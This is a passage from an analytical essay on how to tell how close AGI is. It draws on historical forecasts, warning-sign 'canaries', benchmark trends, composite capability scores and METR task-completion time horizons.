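If k is 0.99, the total is 100. The neutron count climbs steeply as the pile approaches the threshold, and one divided by the count falls towards zero. Fermi plotted a version of that quantity after every few layers so that he could extend the line and see where it would reach zero. He worked out in advance that the 57th layer would be enough. The team finished that layer on the night of 1 December and started the reaction the next day.

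In under four years, Fermi went from guessing that there was a ten per cent chance a nuclear chain reaction was possible to calculating how many layers his pile needed to sustain one. He could do this because he had a theory that defined the threshold in terms of something he could measure as the pile grew, the neutron multiplication factor k. Nobody has an equivalent measure for general intelligence.

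Outsiders could follow fission research only briefly. Anyone who read the physics journals in 1939 could learn that uranium released extra neutrons, and newspapers were already speculating about bombs. Then American physicists stopped publishing on fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the well-known names had disappeared from the journals, correctly guessed that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Most people learned that the bomb was possible when they read about Hiroshima.

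### The cases that make worse stories

People retell these stories because the outcomes were surprising, so the stories are a poor sample of expert forecasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts say 200 inventions are decades away. They are right about 190, and the other ten appear within five years. If writers cover only those ten, their readers will conclude that "decades away" is worthless, even though it was right 95% of the time. Yudkowsky granted that people had also called powered flight decades away when it really was, but he claimed that forecasters feel the same whether the invention is near or far. Testing that claim would take forecasts made far from success as well as near it, and almost all the anecdotes come from forecasts made near it.

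They also leave out the inventions that people wrongly thought were close. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who presided over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion, the reaction that powers the Sun, within two decades. Seventy-one years later, no fusion power station supplies an electricity grid. Bhabha knew fusion was possible because the hydrogen bomb had already worked, but he underestimated how hard it would be to hold extremely hot gas in place.

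In AI, Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1983 the American defence research agency DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative, whose projects included a self-driving vehicle and an automated assistant for fighter pilots. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, describe it as a ten-year pursuit of what we would now call AGI, at about $100 million a year, by an agency that wrongly believed the remaining work was mostly engineering. The programme had specific military goals, so calling it a pursuit of AGI is generous, but DARPA did expect machine intelligence to come much sooner than it did.

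Other projects finished roughly when their planners said they would. When President Kennedy promised in May 1961 to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, the United States had made only one crewed spaceflight, which lasted fifteen minutes. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. NASA had to invent a great deal of equipment, but its engineers could already use Newton's laws to calculate how fast a spacecraft must travel and how much fuel that would take. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a fifteen-year plan and took thirteen years. Its planners knew that the genome had about three billion letters, so they could count how many were left and work out how fast they had to go.

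Apollo and the genome project also make forecasting look better than it is, because people remember large projects that succeeded on time. Still, together with fusion, they show that forecasts of difficult technology aren't always hopeless and don't always underestimate the speed of progress.

### How often does progress jump?

AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, tried to count sudden jumps in technological progress instead of relying on anecdotes. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, completed in 2020, covered nearly forty technological trends, such as ship size, bridge length, the power of explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each trend, the researchers projected earlier progress forward and measured how many years ahead of that projection a new invention was. They called a jump large if it equaled at least a hundred years of progress at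 the previous rate.

They found ten events that clearly met this standard. Nuclear weapons were the most dramatic, putting explosive power per unit of weight thousands of years ahead of trend. The others include the first transatlantic telegraph, the George Washington Bridge in New York, and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones.

Ten jumps in about forty trends is probably more than a fair sample would contain, because the researchers chose trends partly by looking for suspected jumps. Even so, most of the trends they chose had no jump that large and clear. An AI capability's past trend is a sensible first guess at its future, but anyone relying on it should allow for a real chance of being wrong.

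The study doesn't measure whether the builders were surprised. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record for span length, so anyone extrapolating from older bridges would not have predicted it. But its engineers had drawings years before it opened, and people in New York could watch the towers go up. The 1987 superconductor broke its trend just as sharply, but it came out of small laboratories and surprised nearly everyone in the field. People who watch only the trend get no warning of a break, and whether others do depends on how much planning the invention needed.

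### When the rest is engineering

Levin and Maas use the atomic bomb to explain when people can tell how far away a technology is. They doubt that the United States could have built a bomb by 1935, even if it had started in 1932 and spent 40% of its national income, because the government would not have known what to buy. By 1942, physicists had divided the problem into tasks such as separating isotopes, working uranium and plutonium, and designing explosives to compress the core. Engineers could work on all of these at once, and the Manhattan Project paid for several methods where nobody knew which would succeed.

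They call this stage the runway. The main theoretical discoveries are complete, and enough money and engineers can finish the job within several years. Whether a field has reached it depends on the problem's "surface area", their term for how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. A problem that needs one deep idea after another has a small surface area, and hiring a thousand more researchers may barely speed it up. Extra money speeds up progress more as the surface area grows.

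They describe three situations that AI might be in. The runway might lie ahead, with basic discoveries still to make, which they thought most likely in 2020. AI might already be on the runway without most people realising, if making existing systems larger is enough to reach AGI. Or there might never be a runway, if a single cheap discovery suddenly makes existing technology generally intelligent. AGI would then arrive before anyone had seen a plan for it.

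Levin and Maas thought it would be surprising if the path to AGI had no runway, meaning a period of large-scale engineering before the goal is reached. The Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and two giant physics experiments all succeeded through such engineering, and they saw no reason for AGI to be different. But this argument has the same selection bias as collecting surprises, because a list of megaprojects includes only things that needed a megaproject. It leaves out the 1987 superconductor, which a few people with a furnace could make.

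Levin and Maas suggest several signs that a field is near the runway, and AI in 2026 shows some of them. Companies have learned roughly how much performance improves with more computing power and data, a relationship Levin and Maas call the production function. Progress also depends heavily on hardware, which companies can buy more directly than insights, so money seems useful in AI. Another sign is a list of subproblems that would add up to AGI if researchers solved them all, but the experts who publish such lists still disagree about what belongs on them.

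### What $725 billion says about the distance

Outsiders can't inspect a company's private research, so Levin and Maas recommend watching what funders do. A laboratory that suddenly attracts far more money has probably found a way to use it. In 2020, funding levels were clear evidence against a runway. No AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development. Levin and Maas reasoned that those companies would have been investing far more if anyone could have made a convincing case that AGI was within reach.

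Levin and Maas also estimated what an all-out effort would cost. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, and the same share of GDP in 2020 was around $80 billion a year. Levin and Maas thought this was effectively beyond private companies, and that only a few of the richest governments could afford it.

Four private companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, have since planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Financial Times* figures that Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That is nine times the $80 billion. Because the American economy has grown, 0.4% of it is now closer to $125 billion, and the planned spending is nearly six times that.

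This shows that Levin and Maas were wrong about who could afford a sprint, so a government that watches only other governments may miss one that starts elsewhere. It's also good evidence that people with inside knowledge think more computing power will be worth having, which was much less clear in 2020.

The $725 billion is weaker evidence that AGI is close. It pays for data centres and equipment at four competing companies rather than for a single project. The companies duplicate much of each other's work and rent a lot of the computing power to customers, who pay for what the systems can do now. A company that expected AI to become a very good office tool and nothing more might build many of the same data centres. The spending would be strong evidence of a runway only if it were much less likely without one. In 2020, when language models earned very little, an investment of this size would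 have been hard to explain any other way, but in 2026 it has an ordinary commercial explanation.

The funders could also be mistaken about the technology. Levin and Maas allow for this and think governments might start nine premature sprints before one succeeds. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the industry is making this kind of mistake now. He calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). In his view, a system has to learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, and use that knowledge to plan. He founded a company to build such systems, so he has a financial interest in being right, as do the people who disagree with him.

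If LeCun is right, spending more money on current AI will steadily improve it without producing general capability. Work on Rutherford's accelerator could have gone the same way. In the 1930s a rich government could have paid for stronger proton beams every year, and its engineers would have made real progress each time without getting any closer to a power station, because that required a different kind of reaction that had not yet been discovered.

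The comparison fails in one respect, because companies already earn a great deal from language models, while nobody could sell power from a particle accelerator. But those earnings make it harder to detect when an approach is failing to reach its goal. A government paying for accelerators would eventually have noticed that they produced no electricity, but the four companies could earn back everything they spend on data centres even if LeCun is right that language models won't lead to general capability.

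## Can particular achievements serve as warning signs?

Fermi could tell how close his pile was to a chain reaction by tracking a number. Nobody has such a number for general capability, so some people have proposed watching for a task that machines would manage only shortly before reaching it. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, suggested several such tasks in a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". He called them canaries, after the birds that miners took underground because bad air would kill a canary before a person.

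### Choosing a canary

Etzioni named four canaries. The first was a machine that could set its own learning problems, as a teenager does when she decides to learn to drive, notices that her parking is poor and practises it. The second was a car that drove as well as a person. The third was an AI doctor that could interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues, as well as read scans. The fourth was a voice assistant that could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Amazon's Alexa couldn't answer when Etzioni told it that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do.

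Etzioni rejected two famous candidates for warning signs. One was the Turing test, which a machine passes if people talking to it can't tell it from a human. He thought that by the time a machine passed, human-level AI would already have arrived. He also excluded victories at games such as Go, because people had done most of the work of framing the problem and designing the solution.

Etzioni believed that after a canary died there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Response to Oren Etzioni* (2020) agrees that most of these canaries would show that human-level AI was close, but objects that this is why there might not be much time left. Any warning sign involves a trade-off, because one that appears decades before AGI leaves more time to prepare but is little help in deciding when to start.

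Etzioni picked his canaries by intuition. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for finding them. Researchers first ask experts what current systems can't do. Machine learning engineers know the limits of the methods they use every day, even if they have no special knowledge of the route to AGI, and each limit suggests a milestone. The experts then draw a map, with an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first would allow progress on the second. The canaries are the milestones with many arrows leading out of them, or those on the only path to something important.

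To try this out, Cremer and Whittlestone interviewed 25 experts from fields including computer science and neuroscience. They identified three possible canaries from the resulting map. The first was the ability to break an input into parts and slot new values into them, as someone who understands "x is taller than y" can do for any x and y. They thought grammar, mathematical reasoning and several other abilities depended on it. The second was flexible memory, which they expected to make continual learning possible. The third was the ability to reason about things that don't appear in a picture, such as another person's intentions.

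Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map's arrows themselves and called the map far from definitive. They warned that one milestone might turn out to be several, and that a warning sign might appear too soon before the abilities that depend on it for anyone to respond. They also worried that a good map would help people build the technology faster. Still, they thought it better to watch a few false warning signs than to miss a real one.

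It is also hard to tell whether models have the ability that serves as the first canary, slotting new values into separate parts. Language models now write grammatical prose, and OpenAI credits one with solving open problems in mathematics. According to the map, both depend on this ability. Either the models acquired it and nobody announced the warning sign, or the map was wrong about what depends on it. Nobody can check simply by looking inside a model. Testers have to choose a task that seems to require the ability, and a machine may find another way to do the task.

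### The first tasks to fall

Yudkowsky's main objection to warning signs is that nobody knows how much general intelligence a task needs before a machine does it. Some tasks that seem to need a lot turn out to have a shortcut, and machines master those first. The earliest impressive achievements are therefore the ones whose difficulty people overestimated most.

Early achievements can make machines seem closer to general ability than they are, even if experts judge the difficulty of tasks correctly on average. Suppose experts think each of ten tasks requires 55% of human general ability, but the tasks actually require 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100%, which average 55%. When machines reach 20%, they can do two of the tasks, and anyone who trusts the experts will conclude that machines have reached 55%.

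The error reverses later. When machines can do eight of the ten tasks, they have reached 80%, and someone still relying on the 55% figure will underestimate them. Yudkowsky's argument is a strong reason to distrust the first few achievements, but a weaker one once machines can do most of the tasks on a varied list.

His clearest example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Some people had expected this to require progress towards AGI. But Deep Blue used techniques that were hard to apply to anything else, so Yudkowsky thought its victory mostly showed that chess was easier than it had seemed.

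He saw AlphaGo's victory differently because its methods looked fairly general to him, and he took it as evidence that existing techniques would go further than he had expected. One reader of his essay had listed a computer victory at Go among the things that would happen shortly before the end, and became far more worried when AlphaGo won.

Etzioni was less impressed. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he counted AlphaGo among several "very real technical achievements" but argued that a ten-year-old was smarter. In 2020 he added that AlphaZero, a later program that learned to play world-class Go in a few hours, had hardly broadened its scope since 2017. He and Yudkowsky agreed about what AlphaGo had done but disagreed about how far its methods would carry over to other problems, which they couldn't learn from the result of a Go match.

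### How much a sign should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule shows what makes a sign useful. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive within five years. She is watching for a sign that has an 80% chance of appearing if AGI is that close, and a chance f of appearing if it isn't. When she sees the sign, her belief that AGI is close should become:

P(close | sign) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × f)

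Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is close, and that a particular achievement has an 80% chance of appearing if it is. If the achievement also has a 40% chance of appearing when AGI is not close, seeing it raises her belief to 0.08/0.44, or about 18%. A different achievement, with the same 80% chance of appearing when AGI is close but only a 10% chance otherwise, raises her belief to 0.08/0.17, or about 47%, because it gives far fewer false alarms.

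The strength of a sign depends on how many times more likely it is to appear if AGI is close than if it is far off. This ratio is 2 for the weak sign and 8 for the strong one. Three weak signs would together be as good as the strong one (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), but only if they appeared for separate reasons. If one new training method produces all three, the second and third add much less evidence.

The absence of a sign is evidence too. If the strong sign fails to appear, her belief should fall from 10% to about 2%. Etzioni relied on this kind of reasoning when he wrote that his canaries showed how far we were from human-level AI. But a sign's absence is strong evidence only if the sign would probably appear before AGI arrives. If it had just a 30% chance of appearing beforehand, its absence would lower her belief only to 8%.

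Nobody has the data to determine these chances. To check whether the 80% is right, we would need to count how often the sign came first across many histories in which AGI arrived. Yudkowsky imagined collecting these statistics from a thousand Earths, but we have only one, and people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived.

False alarms are a little easier to study. Five years after Deep Blue's victory, and again five years after AlphaGo's, few people thought AGI had arrived, so both were false alarms for anyone who had treated them as five-year warnings. But we can't tell from two famous cases whether f is 10% or 40%, especially since they exclude proposed signs that never appeared. A ten-year warning is even harder to judge. The ten years after AlphaGo's victory ended in March 2026, six months before Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI.

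### Two things that were safely two years away

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He didn't name the event, but it was probably a January 2017 conference whose programme appears in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*. Hassabis, Etzioni and LeCun were all on a panel there about creating human-level AI. If that was the occasion, the two years ended in January 2019.

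One panellist said that no system would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ by only a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. People find this easy. Guessing gives only 50%, and the test's creators believed a machine would need common sense to do much better.

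Most of the dates here come from *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). No system did much better than chance in a 2016 competition. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first system to beat chance scored 57.1% in 2018. One system reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another reached 90.1% that November. The panellist was right by about ten months.

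By then the test's creators no longer thought that passing it showed common sense. Several people had warned them. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that engineers would solve the schemas with clever tricks, without solving the problem of understanding. The researcher Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could probably beat the test, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

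But the result was a better sign than the verdict of the test's creators suggests. The systems that beat the test were language models built on the Transformer, the network design that ChatGPT would soon use. Although poor evidence of common sense, their scores were good evidence that this approach was about to advance much further.

The other panellist chose a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, which took much longer to achieve. *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, by the robotics company Figure, explains some of the difficulties: dishes can be slippery or fragile, racks leave only centimetres of room for error, and every load is different. In January 2026 Figure released a demonstration of its humanoid robot unloading a dishwasher, putting the dishes in cabinets and reloading the dishwasher. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest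 fully autonomous task*, counts 61 separate actions in four minutes.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* says nobody intervened during the demonstration. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* calls this a notable improvement if true, but points out that Figure gave no error rate and didn't say how many attempts the demonstration took. The dishes were also plastic, so nine years after the panel, the demonstration still didn't test whether the robot could avoid breaking them.

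Both panellists' predictions were correct, so experts can sometimes tell what won't happen within two years. But they had offered the two feats as similarly unimpressive, and machines managed them more than six years apart, so experts' sense of how impressive a feat is seems a poor basis for deciding which task will come last.

### What happened to the canaries

Researchers had already made progress toward Etzioni's fourth canary when he introduced it. The trophy question that Alexa got wrong comes from the best-known Winograd schema, and a few months earlier researchers at his own institute had built the system that scored 90.1%. Alexa was a consumer product and lagged well behind the best research. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (October 2020), Etzioni discussed the limitations of OpenAI's new language model and what would make a better Turing test. OpenAI released ChatGPT two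 years later, and soon anyone could have a substantive conversation with a machine on almost any subject. By Etzioni's own description, this warning sign had appeared by 2023.

His second canary, the self-driving car, has been harder to judge. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted a million cars with self-driving hardware on the road within a year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had long been sceptical of such promises, called his post about the delays *AGI Has Been Delayed*. But anyone who took the delays as a sign that all of AI would be late would have been surprised by language models. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other cities, but its cars operate only in areas the company has chosen. Whether this counts as human-level driving depends on whether that standard requires coping with any road.

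The remaining two canaries are even harder to date, because Etzioni didn't specify how well an AI doctor, or a machine that sets its own learning problems, would have to perform to count. People can therefore disagree about whether either one has already appeared.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, has a pass mark. In 2021 Yudkowsky put the probability that AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025 at more than 16%. Longterm Wiki records his forecast as correct. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, put the probability at about 8%. In July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

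Yudkowsky had given a gold medal about twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result should shift an observer's odds towards Yudkowsky's general picture of AI progress by a factor of only about two. Both had thought a gold medal unlikely, so the result is better evidence that AI progress in mathematics was faster than either expected.

### Benchmarks that people expected to last

Researchers have also built benchmarks to expose what the best models can't do. Scores on three of them rose quickly:

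| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

ARC Prize runs the first two benchmarks, which test whether a system can work out unfamiliar puzzles and games. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Epoch AI found errors in the collection and published a corrected version in June 2026. The correction reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the two Tier 4 scores are not strictly comparable.

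Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3. A few weeks after the benchmark launched, ARC Prize scored GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software through which ARC Prize runs every model, and nearly 100% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Anyone who had planned to start preparing when scores first rose clearly above zero would have had only a few months before a model passed 60%.

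OpenAI and ARC Prize interpreted this differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model has reached the limit of what both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 can measure, and the company's president spoke of AGI. In the same announcement, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt called Astra "a meaningful step change". But TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that his colleague Mike Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

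ARC Prize's caution resembles the response of the Winograd test's creators. A sceptic might say that people always demand more once a machine passes a test, but they may also have learned something about the test, as Yudkowsky's selection argument predicts. To tell which explanation is right, people would need to write down beforehand how likely a pass would be if AGI were close and how likely if it weren't. Even if those numbers were only guesses, nobody could adjust them to suit the result.

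The choice of sign also matters a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve a longstanding open problem in mathematics yet score so badly on simple games. OpenAI blamed the harness for part of the gap. That summer, AGI would have seemed close to someone watching for difficult mathematics and still far away to someone watching for unfamiliar games. About five weeks after OpenAI's post, Astra did well at both. One model that succeeds at such different tasks is harder to dismiss than a chess computer, because the same shortcut would have to work for all of them.

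## Can a score, a trend or a survey measure the distance?

A measure that combines hundreds of different tasks should be less likely to mislead than any single achievement. Some researchers combine test scores into a percentage of general capability. Others track the difficulty of the tasks that models can complete, so that forecasters can extend the trend. An older method is to ask experts when they expect AI to reach general capability.

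### What is 57% a percentage of?

In spring 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, estimated that he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World. He didn't say how he had worked this out. Hendrycks and colleagues did explain their 57% for GPT-5. It is the sum of ten scores, each worth up to ten points:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points GPT-5 still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
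| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Storing new memories | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the total rose by 30 points in 29 months. At that pace, the missing 43 points would take another three and a half years, until early 2029. But more than half of them, 23 points, are for storing memories, retrieving memories and speed, where GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4, so there is no trend to extend. The past rise came entirely from other abilities, and GPT-5 already has the maximum score in two of those (mathematics, and reading and writing).

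The points also don't all represent the same amount of ability. A model can earn two points for knowing science and one for moving a mouse pointer quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that unequal weights could be reasonable. If storing memories counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. Aguilera Briones points out that the psychological theory fixes the list of abilities, but whoever applies it to machines still chooses how to weight and combine them.

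*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten abilities to a psychologist's list of sixteen. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the other six, which are physical or sensory abilities such as smell and touch, because they wanted to measure a mind and not its sensors. If all sixteen were weighted equally and GPT-5 scored zero on those six, its total score would be about 36%.

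Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding the scores because excellent mathematics can then make up for having no lasting memory. He uses a range of averages, from the ordinary mean to much stricter ones that penalise low scores. The geometric mean, in the middle of the range, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero would make the result zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny number. GPT-5 gets 16% on this measure. Averaged over the full range, GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%.

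The choice of average changes how much difference a discovery seems to make. Suppose a developer raised GPT-5's memory storage from 0 to 30% and changed nothing else. The ordinary average, which Fourati puts at 58% instead of 57%, would rise to 61%, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. The same improvement would cover a fourteenth of the remaining distance on the first scale and nearly half of it on the second. The ordinary average makes sense if each ability contributes separately, and the geometric mean makes sense if the weakest ability holds back the rest. The right choice depends on how the abilities work together in a system that doesn't exist yet, so arithmetic can't settle it.

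Fourati's own numbers are fragile, however. GPT-5's 16% depends on the tiny number he uses in place of zero, and a number a hundred times smaller would have given about 10%. He also argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's score of between 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. That match was probably a coincidence, because the best models have since solved nearly all of those puzzles, while a model with full marks for everything except storing memories would still have a geometric mean of only about 25%.

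So a score of 57% would mean that a system is 57% of the way to AGI only if every point were equally hard to earn and no ability held back the others. People who accept the score can still disagree about what comes next. Khoja and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both helped write the definition. Khoja expects a near-complete score within a few years, but R&D World quotes Marcus as calling language models "deeply flawed imitators" and saying that people who believe AGI is close are confused.

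Brockman's percentage is harder to interpret. When he gave it, he expected AGI "within the next couple years", and by September he believed it had arrived. Either the remaining quarter took only a few months, or he had changed what he was counting. Without a list of parts like the one behind the 57%, nobody else can check which explanation is right.

### A profile instead of a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, lists ten faculties but doesn't combine them into a total score. Eight are basic: perception, generating output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also based a list of ten on research on the human mind, but the two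 lists differ. Mathematics and reading, which together earn a fifth of the points on the Hendrycks scale, have no separate entry in the DeepMind list, and neither does speed.

Burnell and colleagues propose testing an AI system on each of ten faculties, using private tests that it can't have seen in training. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions. Researchers would then report the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. A system that beat half the sample in all ten would probably cope well with many real situations. Burnell and colleagues wouldn't draw a conclusion even if a system beat 99% of people in every faculty, because no sample of people covers everything humans can do.

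The percentage of people a model outscores is easier to understand than its raw score, but it can give very late warning. Suppose that nearly all adults score between 80 and 95 on a test of learning new rules. A model that improved from 20 to 75 over five years would still outscore almost nobody. Fifteen more points could then take it past most adults. The percentage would jump suddenly, although the raw score had been rising all along.

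Nobody has yet published a profile of a real system by this method. Burnell and colleagues illustrated it with three hypothetical profiles, and said that good tests were lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Continual learning is among the abilities that lack good tests, though it is where a measurement would be most useful.

### How long a task can a model finish?

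METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure for measuring a model's time horizon. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

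chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and k controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If k is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 80% of fifteen-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long a model can run, and models usually finish much faster than people do. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

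| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about one working week |

The first four values come from METR (2026), which published them before correcting an error that had inflated recent results by up to 20%. The last value comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes it from The Information's account of an update that METR released on 20 November.

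The measurements get less precise towards the bottom of the table. For Claude Opus 4.5, the range of plausible values ran from under three hours to about twelve. METR had 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. When a model completes nearly every task, there are also too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate would drop to half. METR therefore warned in May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

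The choice of tasks affects the trend as well as the individual estimates. When METR enlarged its task collection in January, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models hadn't changed. On the new tasks, the horizon appeared to have doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old ones. METR thinks the new collection is better, which seems reasonable, but part of the apparent speed-up came from changing the tasks.

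The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure", which suggests that the difficulty has continued.

### From sixteen hours to a working year

A steady trend gives a date only if someone chooses an endpoint. If AGI requires a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 125-fold from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours, which takes about seven doublings. The doubling time is 89 days on METR's trend since 2024, 196 days on its trend since 2019, and close to four months in several readings from 2026.

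| Time per doubling | Time from 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years |
| 4 months | 2.3 years |
| 196 days | 3.7 years |

If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it would reach one working month in about 13 months, one working year in about 28, and three working years in about 34. The longest of these tasks is 36 times as long as the shortest, but the dates are only 21 months apart. This is a strength of the method, because people who disagree widely about the endpoint can still roughly agree on the date. But changing the endpoint still moves the forecast, even when nothing about AI has changed. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, cut the horizon he requires from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that alone brings the date forward by about six months.

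The November reading allows a partial check of the trend. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours" in March 2026, and at four months per doubling, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in July 2028. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had a horizon of "about a work week", or about 40 hours. At the latest pace Faisal gives, one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in May 2028. The two dates are close, so the trend seems to have held for another half-year, although both starting horizons are imprecise.

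*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error used up a large share of companies' computing power. The time horizon is still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, so the slowdown hasn't happened yet. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher abandoned her expectation that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours. Extending the current trend from Astra gives roughly 80 hours.

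Whether a 2,000-hour horizon would amount to AGI is much less certain. METR's tasks have clear instructions and scores that a computer can calculate, and the people it times are closer to new hires than to experienced staff. In other fields METR found similar growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some essential kind of work is a thousand times shorter, catching up would take ten more doublings, or more than three years even at four months each.

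Judgement may be one such kind of work. According to Newsroom America's account of the November update, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks matter for AI research, but a program can't easily check the answers, which makes it harder to train models on them.

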